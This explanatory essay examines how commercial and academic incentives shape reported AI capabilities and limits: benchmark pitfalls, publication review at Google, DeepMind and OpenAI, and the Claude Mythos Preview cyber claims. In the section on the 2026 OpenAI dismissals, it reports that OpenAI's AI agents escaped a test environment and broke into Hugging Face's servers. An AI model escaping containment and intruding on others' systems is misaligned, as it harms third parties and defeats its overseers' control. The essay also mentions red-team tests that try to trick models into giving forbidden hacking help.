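# How incentives shape what industry and academic researchers report about the limits of AI

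## Claims about what AI can and cannot do, and how they go wrong

Researchers at companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems and researchers at universities both publish findings on what those systems can do. A company researcher usually has early access to the newest models, a large computing budget, and an employer that sells the product being tested. A university researcher usually has less access and less computing power, and builds a career on papers that journals and conferences accept. The direction of any bias has to be established from evidence, because each group may have reasons to exaggerate either the abilities of AI or its failings. Companies can gain from advertising a weakness or a danger, for example, and academics also announce successes of their own.

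Much of the dispute concerns large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce text. They can now also write code, search the web and operate other software.

### The claims and the tests behind them

A capability claim is a statement about whether, or how well, an AI system can do a task, such as "this model fixes 80% of these software bugs". A limitation claim is a capability claim that a system, or AI in general, fails at something, such as "language models cannot plan". A breakthrough claim is a capability claim that a system does something AI could not do before, or outperforms people or earlier methods, such as "this program reads X-rays more accurately than radiologists".

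Most of these claims rest on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. GPQA-Diamond, for example, has 198 multiple-choice science questions, and the score is the percentage answered correctly. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) point out in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that someone has to decide which questions represent the ability and what counts as success, so what the benchmark measures always differs somewhat from the ability that matters in use. A model that sorts film reviews well on a test set of mixed genres may do worse for a website that covers only romantic comedies.

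Elicitation is everything a tester does to draw out a model's performance, including choosing the prompts, reasoning settings, tools and number of attempts. For example, a tester might let a model run code during a mathematics test. Agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) also need a scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes and work in steps.

Overclaiming means reporting a system as more capable than the evidence shows, for example by announcing human-level translation after a test on a few news articles. Underclaiming, a term from *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021), means reporting systems as less capable than they are, often by citing the failures of older ones.

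Papers can overstate or understate what AI can do when they test particular models but draw conclusions about "AI" or "language models" in general. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models and estimated that 52.5% of the abstracts make such class-level claims. Their illustrations include a positive claim, "AI shows promise in tutoring", and a negative one, "LLMs fail at ECG interpretation". Both omit the model's name and settings. The audit detected no difference between papers with positive and negative conclusions in how far the tested models were behind the frontier model, the most capable one publicly available at the time.

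### Why "cannot" is harder to show than "can"

According to the standard analysis that Harding and Sharadin start from, a model is able to do a task if and only if there exists some set of background conditions in which it reliably succeeds across instances of the task. Background conditions include the prompt, the tools and the method of sampling answers. Written out for a model M, a task T and conditions B:

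- M can do T: for at least one B, M reliably succeeds at T.
- M cannot do T: for every B, M does not reliably succeed at T.

One success is therefore enough to show that an AI can do a task, provided that luck and memory do not explain it. A failure rules out only one B, and the number of possible Bs is open-ended. Harding and Sharadin compare such a failure to that of an appraiser who misjudges a vase in a badly lit room but still has the ability to spot forgeries.

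Test set-ups affect results a good deal, though unevenly. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, let six models use far more tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, than published tests usually allow. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 percentage points to scores on average. On Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge across many fields, raising it from 64,000 to 5 million added 11.9. The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark whose usual limit is already generous, nearly doubling the limit added 0.3 points.

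The scaffold can matter even more. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models with three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of tasks for a general assistant such as looking things up and reading files. The choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on the harder tasks by 28 points. That figure excludes runs spoiled by a software defect; if those runs are counted as failures, the gap is 14 points. The baseline scaffold also had somewhat different tools, so not all of the gap is due to the scaffold's structure. Still, the research group Epoch AI describes similar effects on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software bugs, where changing only the scaffold makes a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold, but the results contradicted this.

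Small handicaps also compound. Gringras and Salahshoor calculate that if nine settings each preserve 90% of a model's performance, and if they act independently, the model keeps only 39% of its performance (0.9 to the ninth power). They acknowledge that independence is a simplification, since a good setting in one place can make up for a poor one elsewhere.

Some recorded failures come from faults in the test or the computing infrastructure rather than the model. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified No Longer Measures Frontier Coding Capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the problems that models often failed, which made up about 27.6% of that benchmark. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or roughly a sixth of the whole benchmark, had faulty tests that rejected working solutions. Anthropic found that as many as 6% of the tasks in its runs of another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, failed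 because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Ambiguous wording or a program that misreads the answer can also cause a failure on a single question, which is why *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats one failed item as "an observation rather than a diagnosis".

Repeating a failed test gives only limited evidence that a system cannot do a task. If a system fails n independent attempts in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence, so a hundred straight failures are compatible with a 3% success rate. The bound goes back to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies it to safety tests in which no harmful behaviour appears. The bound covers only the set-up tested, so a thousand failures with a bad prompt are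 mostly evidence about the prompt.

A claim that AI cannot do something is stronger when testers vary the conditions and the failure persists. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, McFadyen and colleagues raised the token limit from 16,000 to 10 million, and scores rose by 0.3 points. They note that another scaffold might do better, but this result is much better evidence of a real limitation than a single low score would be.

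### When a success misleads

"One clean success" requires more than a correct answer. If a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34, the model's answer is right but is no evidence that it can add. Harding and Sharadin use this example to argue that the standard analysis is incomplete, and that the best explanation of the output must also be that it was directed at the task. In the practical test they offer, the answer should change when a relevant detail changes, such as 23 becoming 24, and stay the same when an irrelevant one does, such as "plus" replacing the plus sign. They cite earlier work on BERT, a language model from 2018, which scored well on judging whether one sentence follows from another largely by using crude shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premise. Its performance dropped on examples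 where the shortcuts gave the wrong answer.

Memorisation is the more common worry with current models, because their training text may contain the test. In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce either the original human-written fix or exact details of the problem text for certain tasks. The extent of leakage varies widely between models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, leak together with their reference solutions from ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, against 9% from DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. Both are base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The paper proposes recomputing scores with every leaked item marked wrong. This gives a lower bound rather than a corrected estimate, since a model might also have been able to work out an answer it had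 memorised.

Selecting successes from many attempts misleads in a simpler way. A model that succeeds on one attempt in twenty will produce about three successes in sixty attempts, which is enough for an impressive demonstration. Readers therefore need to know how many attempts were made and who selected the successful ones. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of a model's submissions was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger token limit raised the score by 15.5 points when the model was told after each submission whether it was right, and by 8.3 points when it was not. Whether the higher figure is fair depends on whether the user can check the model's answers. A programmer can often run the code to see whether it works, but a patient has no comparable way to check medical advice.

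### Selective publication

A set of true reports can still mislead if researchers publish some kinds of result more readily than others. Suppose that a share p of all tests of a system come out favourable to it, and that researchers publish a favourable result with probability a and an unfavourable one with probability b. Of all tests, a share pa then becomes published good news and a share (1 − p)b becomes published bad news. The favourable share of what a reader sees is

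pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

Take 100 tests, half of them favourable, so that p = 0.5. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.4, researchers publish 40 favourable results and 20 unfavourable ones, and the literature looks 67% favourable. Swap the two probabilities and they publish 20 and 40, which makes it 33%. The system and the tests are the same in both cases, and nobody has written anything false. (The numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic and are not estimates for any real group.)

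The formula is simpler in terms of odds. The published odds of a favourable result equal the true odds, p/(1 − p), multiplied by a/b, so only the ratio of the two publication probabilities matters. A field that publishes 8% of its favourable results and 4% of its unfavourable ones skews the odds as much as one that publishes 80% and 40%. Without knowing that ratio, nobody can infer p from the published share. A literature that is 67% favourable could come from a system that passes half its tests, if favourable results are twice as likely to be published, or from one that passes 80%, if unfavourable results are twice as likely to be published. When a = b, the published share equals p, so a one-sided literature does not by itself show that anyone is withholding results.

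The model's main weakness is that it takes p as given, when testers also influence it. Using an old AI model or a poor set-up lowers p, and leaked answers raise it, so two groups could each publish every result and still disagree.

### Replication, re-test and four verdicts

One way outsiders can check a capability claim is replication, which means testing the same system or one as close to it as possible. Epoch AI does this for the GPQA-Diamond benchmark and finds that the scores AI developers report match independent runs. In one comparison, it tested whether each developer's score differed significantly from its own, which had a standard error of about 2 to 3 percentage points. That test can detect discrepancies of roughly 4 to 6 points or more, but it would miss smaller exaggerations.

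A re-test means running the same task on a newer system. "The Last Ones" is a simulated network attack that the UK AI Security Institute scores by 32 milestones. In the data McFadyen and colleagues analysed, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, stopped improving at what looked like the limit of its ability, while Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, levelled off at a high rate of completion. The later result shows that the earlier limit no longer holds for AI in general, but not that anyone misjudged Sonnet 4.5. As Gringras and Salahshoor argue, a finding is not less true because the system tested is behind the frontier.

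Together the two checks lead to one of four verdicts, shown here for a limitation claim.

| Verdict | What establishes it |
|---|---|
| Wrong when made | The same system succeeds in a replication, with a set-up that was available at the time |
| True of the tested system but stated too broadly | The tested system does fail, but another system of the same date succeeds |
| True then and since outdated | No system of that date succeeds, but a newer one does in a re-test |
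| Still true | Current frontier models fail as well, under strong elicitation |

Whether a claim holds up depends on its wording. If someone later finds a prompt that works, "the model cannot do this" turns out to be false, while "the model failed with this prompt" is still true. Breakthrough claims can go wrong in the same ways. A breakthrough claim is wrong when made if the score came from leaked answers, and too broad if the system performs as reported on the benchmark but not on similar tasks outside it. A claim to be the best in the field becomes outdated when something better arrives. Sometimes there isn't enough evidence to judge a claim, for instance when a company has withdrawn the old model and nobody can replicate the test.

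### Who counts as industry

Industry researchers work for companies that build or sell AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Academic researchers work or study at universities. Independent non-profits, such as Epoch AI and the evaluation group METR, test models without selling them, though they may depend on companies for access. Government bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute, and researchers who work alone, such as Starace, belong to none of these groups.

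The labels describe roles more than people, because many researchers hold two roles. The UK institute's study of token limits has five authors, one of whom also lists an affiliation with the University of Oxford and another with Harvard.

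## How companies decide which findings about their own models to publish

Company researchers usually need permission to publish a paper, while university researchers can usually post one online the day they finish it. A company's managers, lawyers and communications staff may approve the paper, ask for changes, delay it or refuse it, and their reasons may have nothing to do with whether the results are correct. If a company publishes favourable results more readily than unfavourable ones, the difference probably arises during this review.

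### From draft to publication

Google's procedure in 2020 is the best documented. The Reuters journalists Dave and Dastin described it in *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020), using internal webpages, correspondence and interviews with staff. Google already reviewed papers for problems such as the disclosure of trade secrets. That year it added a "sensitive topics" review, which asked researchers to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before working on any of dozens of topics, including face analysis, self-driving vehicles, systems that recommend content, and bias in Google's own services. Company officials also intervened late in some projects.

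In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, had introduced a tougher internal review of its papers. The laboratory had also reportedly placed a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, which produces text or images (recounted in Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*).

Of these controls, only an outright refusal to publish hides an existing unfavourable result from readers entirely. A consultation before a project begins can prevent a test, which leaves no result to publish and no draft to leak. An edit keeps the result but changes how readers understand it. An embargo delays the result, and findings about AI go out of date quickly. If a paper on Claude Sonnet 4.5's apparent limit in the simulated network attack had been finished in September 2025 and then held for six months,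 it would have appeared only weeks before a newer model passed that limit.

### Google's edits in 2020

Dave and Dastin reported at least three cases in which Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. The best evidence concerns a paper on recommendation systems, the software that chooses what to show a YouTube viewer next. The reporters saw a draft and had the correspondence read to them, so their account does not depend on anyone's memory. A senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", and added that this did not mean hiding from "the real challenges". The authors then removed all references to Google products. In the draft they had raised concerns that such systems can promote disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation, but in the published version they wrote that the systems can promote accurate information, fairness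 and diversity of content.

Another paper was about AI for understanding a foreign language. One source told Reuters that its authors softened a reference to mistakes by Google Translate after company reviewers asked them to. The published text still mentions a step to "review and fix inaccurate translations", which suggests that there were some.

The reporters also described a paper showing that AI can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from its training data, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. Researchers and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails about it. According to a person familiar with the matter, a draft explained how such disclosures could infringe copyright or violate European privacy law. The authors removed the discussion of legal risks but kept the technical finding, and Google published the paper.

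Of these findings, only the one about Google Translate is strictly a claim about limitations, while the others concern harm. All three papers were published, so the episode is good evidence that managers influenced wording and emphasis, but weaker evidence that they buried results. Anyone who only counted publications would miss this influence.

Google declined to comment on the Reuters report. Jeff Dean, a senior vice president, had said earlier that month that the company's researchers had published more than 200 papers on developing AI responsibly in the past year. He also said that Google was improving its review process, because too many checks "can become cumbersome". Google therefore allowed many such papers to be published, but there is no count of the papers it stopped for comparison.

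Dean was responding to a dispute over another paper. Timnit Gebru, who led Google's AI ethics team with Margaret Mitchell, said that the company fired her after she questioned an order not to publish research on how AI that mimics speech could disadvantage marginalised groups. Google said it had accepted her resignation. Dean objected that the paper dwelled on potential harms and left out efforts to address them. A journal's reviewer might well raise the same objection, but an author can take a rejected paper to another journal, while an employee who publishes against orders risks losing their job. Reuters could not determine whether the paper had gone through the "sensitive topics" review.

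### DeepMind's stricter vetting in 2025

In an April 2025 Financial Times report, seven current and former DeepMind scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, which they said were meant to protect the company's competitive edge (The Next Web, *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). Researchers now needed several approvals before publishing, according to Investing.com's summary of the report, *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). Three former scientists said the company was reluctant to release studies that could help competitors, or that showed weaknesses in Gemini, Google's family of language models, compared with rivals such as OpenAI's GPT-4. Some employees said they could not publish certain papers at all (ITdaily, *Gemini Above All*).

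DeepMind replied that it was still committed to publishing research. It said the changes were meant to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community.

Google DeepMind also reportedly held back research that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, which summarizes a Financial Times report. A company that wanted only to look better than its rivals would have published that work. DeepMind may have wanted to avoid trading accusations in public, or doubted that customers would distinguish one company's flaws from another's.

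If DeepMind withheld only Gemini's failures, Gemini would look too good beside its competitors. If it withheld failures of both companies' models, whatever its reason, readers might still get a roughly fair comparison but overestimate what language models in general can do.

Secrecy about valuable techniques also keeps favourable results from being published. If a company cuts its publication of favourable and unfavourable results in the same proportion, the favourable share stays the same, so tighter control does not by itself make its publications more favourable overall. However, a company can keep a technique secret and still advertise what the resulting model can do, and benchmark scores have remained a standard part of model launches. An embargo on methods may therefore hide how a system succeeds while the launch still publicises its success, whereas findings about weaknesses have no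 product launch to publicise them.

Restrictive rules can also make it harder for a company to hire and keep researchers. Nolan reports figures from Zeki Data, a firm that tracks technical hiring, showing that DeepMind hired about 12 research and advanced engineering staff for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder noted that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules. Current and former staff gave several other reasons for the departures, including higher pay elsewhere and low morale. The figures therefore cannot show how much the rules contributed, but they suggest why a laboratory that recruits scientists would hesitate to bar them from publishing altogether.

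### What unnamed sources can establish

Most of the evidence about publication review comes from anonymous sources, because employees who describe internal decisions can lose their jobs. Their testimony is most reliable on whether a review procedure exists. Eight current and former employees told Reuters that Google's "sensitive topics" process added a round of review, and the reporters could compare their accounts with the company's internal webpages. Seven scientists described DeepMind's rules, and DeepMind acknowledged updating its policies but disputed what the update meant.

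Claims about a particular paper need more support. The evidence about the recommendation paper includes a draft, correspondence and a published version that anyone can read. The claim that a sentence about Google Translate was softened rests on a single source. Outsiders cannot check whether the results in the unpublished DeepMind papers were sound, or whether managers stopped the papers because they were unwelcome or because they were weak.

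Unnamed sources cannot establish how often this happens. People angry about a decision have more reason to call a journalist than people whose papers were approved without trouble, and a few vivid cases could occur whether the practice is rare or routine. An estimate would need a list of the papers staff submitted for approval, what each one found, and what the company decided. Neither the Google nor the DeepMind reporting includes such a list.

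An account from a named researcher removes some of these doubts. Nicholas Carlini, who studies how attackers can make AI systems misbehave, left DeepMind in March 2025 after seven years at Google. In *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025), he wrote that getting papers approved had become "considerably more difficult", and he blamed the laboratory's leadership, not his colleagues or immediate managers. He said he had kept publishing only by forcing his papers through regardless of the rules. A company with strict review may therefore still publish a steady flow of critical papers if a few stubborn and well-known authors push for them.

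Carlini's account has limits because he declined to make the details of his complaints public and was joining Anthropic, a competitor whose approach to publishing security research he praised. He also acknowledged that he had received special assurances there and did not know whether others would get them.

### OpenAI's economic research and the dismissals of 2026

In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing negative findings from its economic research team. According to Gizmodo's summary of the report, *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, the issue had led at least two employees to leave, including Tom Cunningham, a data scientist who moved to METR. Around the time he left, Cunningham wrote in an internal message that the team was in effect working as the company's advocacy arm. The team's head, the economist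 Aaron Chatterji, reported to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. The team had recently published a finding that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day.

The team reported to the part of the company responsible for its public position, but this does not show that anyone there changed a result. Cunningham's message is one departing employee's judgement. It fits an earlier complaint by Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, who left in 2024 and wrote publicly that the constraints on publishing had become too much. His explanation was fairly mild. He said the company was so prominent, and reviewed its output from so many angles, that it was hard to publish on every topic he cared about.

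The findings at issue in the WIRED report included data on jobs that AI might replace. Such findings are bad publicity, but they point to AI's strength, because a system has to be quite capable to replace a worker. If OpenAI held such work back, the published record would have leaned towards understating what AI can do. A company that withholds embarrassing findings can therefore make its product look more capable than it is, by hiding failures, or less capable, by hiding evidence that it works too well.

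A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 concerned what staff may tell outsiders. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company confirmed on October 9 that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, but gave no more specific reason. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

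The three researchers accused OpenAI of putting corporate interests before safety. Korbak wrote that he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate an incident that July, in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring and, according to the researchers' letter, had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

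The public record does not show which account is right. Both sides agree that the dismissals concerned how the researchers handled or communicated information, but they disagree about whether the researchers broke a legitimate rule. Neither side has said that OpenAI stopped a particular finding from being published, and METR had published a detailed report on the incident in late August. The dismissals could still affect later findings. The researchers feared that the company's internal and external statements about their firing had already discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly on safety. If so, staff may choose not to write up some results, which would then never reach a formal review.

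### Unfavourable results that companies do publish

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how well AI agents do the company's own research work, shows that the company publishes at least some unwelcome results. Its subtitle, "The jagged frontier", refers to uneven performance. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures. OpenAI estimated that between August 1 and October 18 its agents succeeded without human help in 79% of attempts at monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% of attempts at writing code for running and serving models. In October they completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight.

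These numbers come from work inside the company, so outsiders could not have produced them, and OpenAI could have withheld them at little risk. It also cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, so the figures do not isolate changes in ability. But the low scores were easier to admit because the same table showed them improving. The rate for two-to-four-hour tasks had doubled from 23% in March, and the rate for longer tasks had risen from 13%.

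OpenAI's advice in February 2026 to stop using SWE-bench Verified was less comfortable for the company. OpenAI had released the benchmark itself in August 2024, and companies across the industry regularly cited their scores on it when they launched models. OpenAI's report that the test was contaminated cast doubt on those scores, including its own. Because its competitors' scores were also affected, OpenAI may not have lost much ground to them.

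Companies also publish failures in less detail than successes. OpenAI published a collection of cases in which its model GPT-5 had helped scientists, and stated that the examples were curated, not a systematic sample. It warned that the model sometimes invents citations or plausible-looking proofs, misses subtleties of a field and follows unproductive lines of reasoning. The warning is frank, but readers get worked examples of success and only a general list of failings, and cannot calculate a success rate from them.

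Emphasis also matters in OpenAI's 69-page August 2026 report on business use of ChatGPT. The report focused on rapid growth and a "frontier gap" between companies that used AI heavily and those that did not. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI's 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn't address the biggest question* that a small table on page 35 contains a null result. After controlling for other factors, the researchers found no statistically significant relationship between how much a company's employees used ChatGPT and its revenue per employee.

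The table tested whether companies that already earned more per employee went on to use ChatGPT more intensively. Its revenue figures dated from before the employees began using ChatGPT, as a correction to Forlini's article made clear, so they could not show any effect of the product. The table addresses a minor question, so it suits a less prominent place in the report. Forlini's better criticism is that OpenAI did not extend the analysis to revenue after adoption, which is what a business customer would want to know. If a company never runs such an analysis, it has no unfavourable result to hold back in review.

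### Whether company optimism is sincere

Company researchers might publish optimistic findings simply because they believe them. If so, they should be just as optimistic when they are not addressing customers. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey published by Anthropic, is a partial test of this. Anthropic asked its own staff and the American public mostly the same questions. According to a Korean summary, PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults answered in August 2026.

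The staff were far more optimistic than the public about what AI would be able to do by 2030. Of the employees, 91% expected it to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by then, against 39% of the public. Over half expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their current work, compared with 5% of American workers. This optimism is hard to dismiss as a sales pitch. People have little reason to exaggerate predictions about their own jobs for advertising, and staff who expected AI to do more of their work also expected higher unemployment, as did the public.

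The two groups held similar views of what AI can do now, as PyTorchKR notes, so staff do not necessarily overrate today's systems. However, 59% of staff reported that a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 26% of the adults who use it at work. Better tools, more practice, more suitable tasks or enthusiasm could each explain part of that difference, but the survey cannot separate their effects.

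The comparison has other weaknesses for this purpose. The respondents all worked for one company, which ran and published the survey, and not all of them were researchers. Most importantly, the comparison group was the public. Academics who study AI might share the staff's expectations, in which case the survey would reflect expertise more than employment.

Employees' sincere beliefs can also align with their financial interests. Optimists are more likely to join an AI company, and Nolan reports that shares in OpenAI and Anthropic helped draw researchers away from DeepMind before either company went public. An employee who holds such shares may sincerely come to believe claims that would make the shares more valuable. Readers would then face the same bias as if the employee were exaggerating on purpose, but with less reason to suspect it.

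Sincere optimism could explain why an author chooses hopeful questions or why a Google manager finds a draft too gloomy. It is a poor explanation for DeepMind's reported reluctance to release studies in which Gemini did worse than GPT-4, because a manager who was confident in the model would have had little to fear from a result they expected the next version to overturn.

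## Who gains when a model is reported as dangerous

A company can benefit from publishing an alarming finding about its own model, even if it looks as if it is acting against its own interests. A model has to be capable to be dangerous, so customers can take the finding as evidence that the product is powerful. A developer can have commercial reasons to overclaim by exaggerating a model's danger or to underclaim by playing it down.

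### How a warning can make or lose money

The simplest way to profit from a warning is to use it as advertising. If companies do this, we would expect them to describe a model's dangerous abilities in striking terms at launch, and outside testers to find the model less dangerous than the company claimed.

A warning can also build support for rules that hurt a company's competitors more than the company itself. A large company can afford licences and compulsory safety tests more easily than a start-up can. If companies issue warnings for this reason, we would expect them to also propose rules that they already satisfy. In *Is There a Secret Reason for the Industry-Wide AI Slowdown?*, Tangermann (2026) reports a related suspicion about calls by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk in the summer of 2026 to slow AI development. The technology journalist Steven Vaughan-Nichols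 argued that a slowdown might keep smaller American rivals from catching up and save OpenAI money on research.

Governments may restrict a company that warns about its own model. A developer that fears this has reason to test less thoroughly or describe its results more mildly, and this incentive should grow as regulators gain power.

Even without a regulator, a low estimate of danger can let a company release a model sooner and with fewer safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes some stricter safeguards. In tests designed to trick the model into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky. Such refusals can also block legitimate security work. A company that wanted to avoid these delays and restrictions would tend to rate its models just below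 the level that triggers stricter safeguards.

### The charge that danger is a selling point

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander answers three versions of the charge that AI companies warn of catastrophe for profit, all of which he considers clearly false. One is that the warnings are advertising, because an AI clever enough to kill everyone must be clever enough for office work. Another is that they distract the press from present harms such as plagiarism and water use. The most popular is that they are meant to bring about regulatory capture, in which safety rules leave the market to a few large, well-connected companies.

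Alexander argues that experts without ties to AI companies are just as worried. His main evidence is a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted safety research to be given higher priority. Alexander also cites people who risked money to speak freely, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement clause, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. The survey shows that worry is common among researchers with no AI product to sell, but it does not show whether company staff worry more. Not all company heads express alarm. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award for his work on deep learning, runs a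 $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried.

Alexander also points out that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. Amodei took part in a long debate about the risks of superintelligence in October 2013, when he did not work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested that AI laboratories form a coalition to avoid an arms race. Hedley later told the New Yorker that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win, so at least one executive saw little commercial value in a coalition.

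Finally, Alexander argues that such plots would be "incredibly dumb". The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in 2026, which gives this some support. But companies sometimes carry out foolish plans, so the argument alone does little to rule out such plots.

Together, these points make it very unlikely that companies invented the idea of catastrophic AI risk to sell products or shut out rivals. They are weaker evidence against the claim that companies profit from a belief they sincerely hold. A worried executive can still notice which warnings attract customers and ask for rules that suit a large company. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, for instance, calls for security requirements on developers like OpenAI, but also on the services that host and run models and on the businesses that build products with them. Both a sincere safety advocate and a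 company seeking to burden others would ask for this.

A 2013 warning about superintelligence also doesn't show whether a particular 2026 model can do what its developer says. Sincere alarm could even make someone more likely to overrate a model in good faith. Alexander describes Amodei at OpenAI as "anxious to the point of paranoia" and constantly insisting that the company's work was too dangerous to release. Tangermann cites another narrow charge, the writer Cory Doctorow's claim that the industry and the press may be exaggerating how dangerous recent hacks by AI agents were. Answering charges like these requires evidence about the systems and incidents involved.

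### What Anthropic claimed for Claude Mythos Preview

The best-documented case began on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) described the model as "a leap" in finding and exploiting software flaws, and said AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at this work. Mythos Preview had reportedly found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Logan Graham, who led Anthropic's team for testing dangerous abilities, went further in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). He said the model could find "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities", whereas its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had found about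 500 previously unknown ones in open-source software.

Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. It offered up to $100 million in free usage, after which participants would pay. Anthropic gave up public sales by restricting the release, but it also put the product in front of some of the largest possible customers, so either caution or marketing could explain the decision.

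Most outsiders could not test Anthropic's Mythos model, which made them suspicious. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the AI critic Gary Marcus quoted one person who said the announcement "smells overhyped" for this reason. Even Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast, who had made an explainer video about the model, later put himself at 50/50 on whether people had overstated its abilities, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*.

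The UK government's AI Security Institute did have access. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete "The Last Ones", the institute's simulated network attack. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, against 16 for Opus 4.6. The institute called this a step up, but noted that the simulated network had no active defenders and that it could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

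### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Part of the disagreement came from treating two abilities as one. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence from June, distinguished finding a flaw from developing an exploit, which means working out how to take advantage of the flaw.

Epoch AI largely confirmed Anthropic's claim about exploits. It used a hacking version of its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from about fifteen benchmarks into one capability score per model. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, so the size of Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is uncertain. Some of the scores also came from tests that developers ran themselves, including one of the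 four scores that contributed most to the jump.

Epoch AI also explained why some observers had seen little difference between the two models. Some published tests had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave to partners in April. Several older benchmarks were also nearly solved, so a better model could not score much higher on them.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of recorded flaws of high or critical severity was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But spending on searching for flaws had also risen sharply, partly because Anthropic provided free usage, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program whose maintainers had already used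 several AI scanners. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better at finding flaws than earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that its advantage over its predecessors in this area was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better.

### What the count of fixed flaws adds

Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) provides a longer record. The totals below are as of November 2 and cover all Claude models, not only Mythos Preview.

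| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
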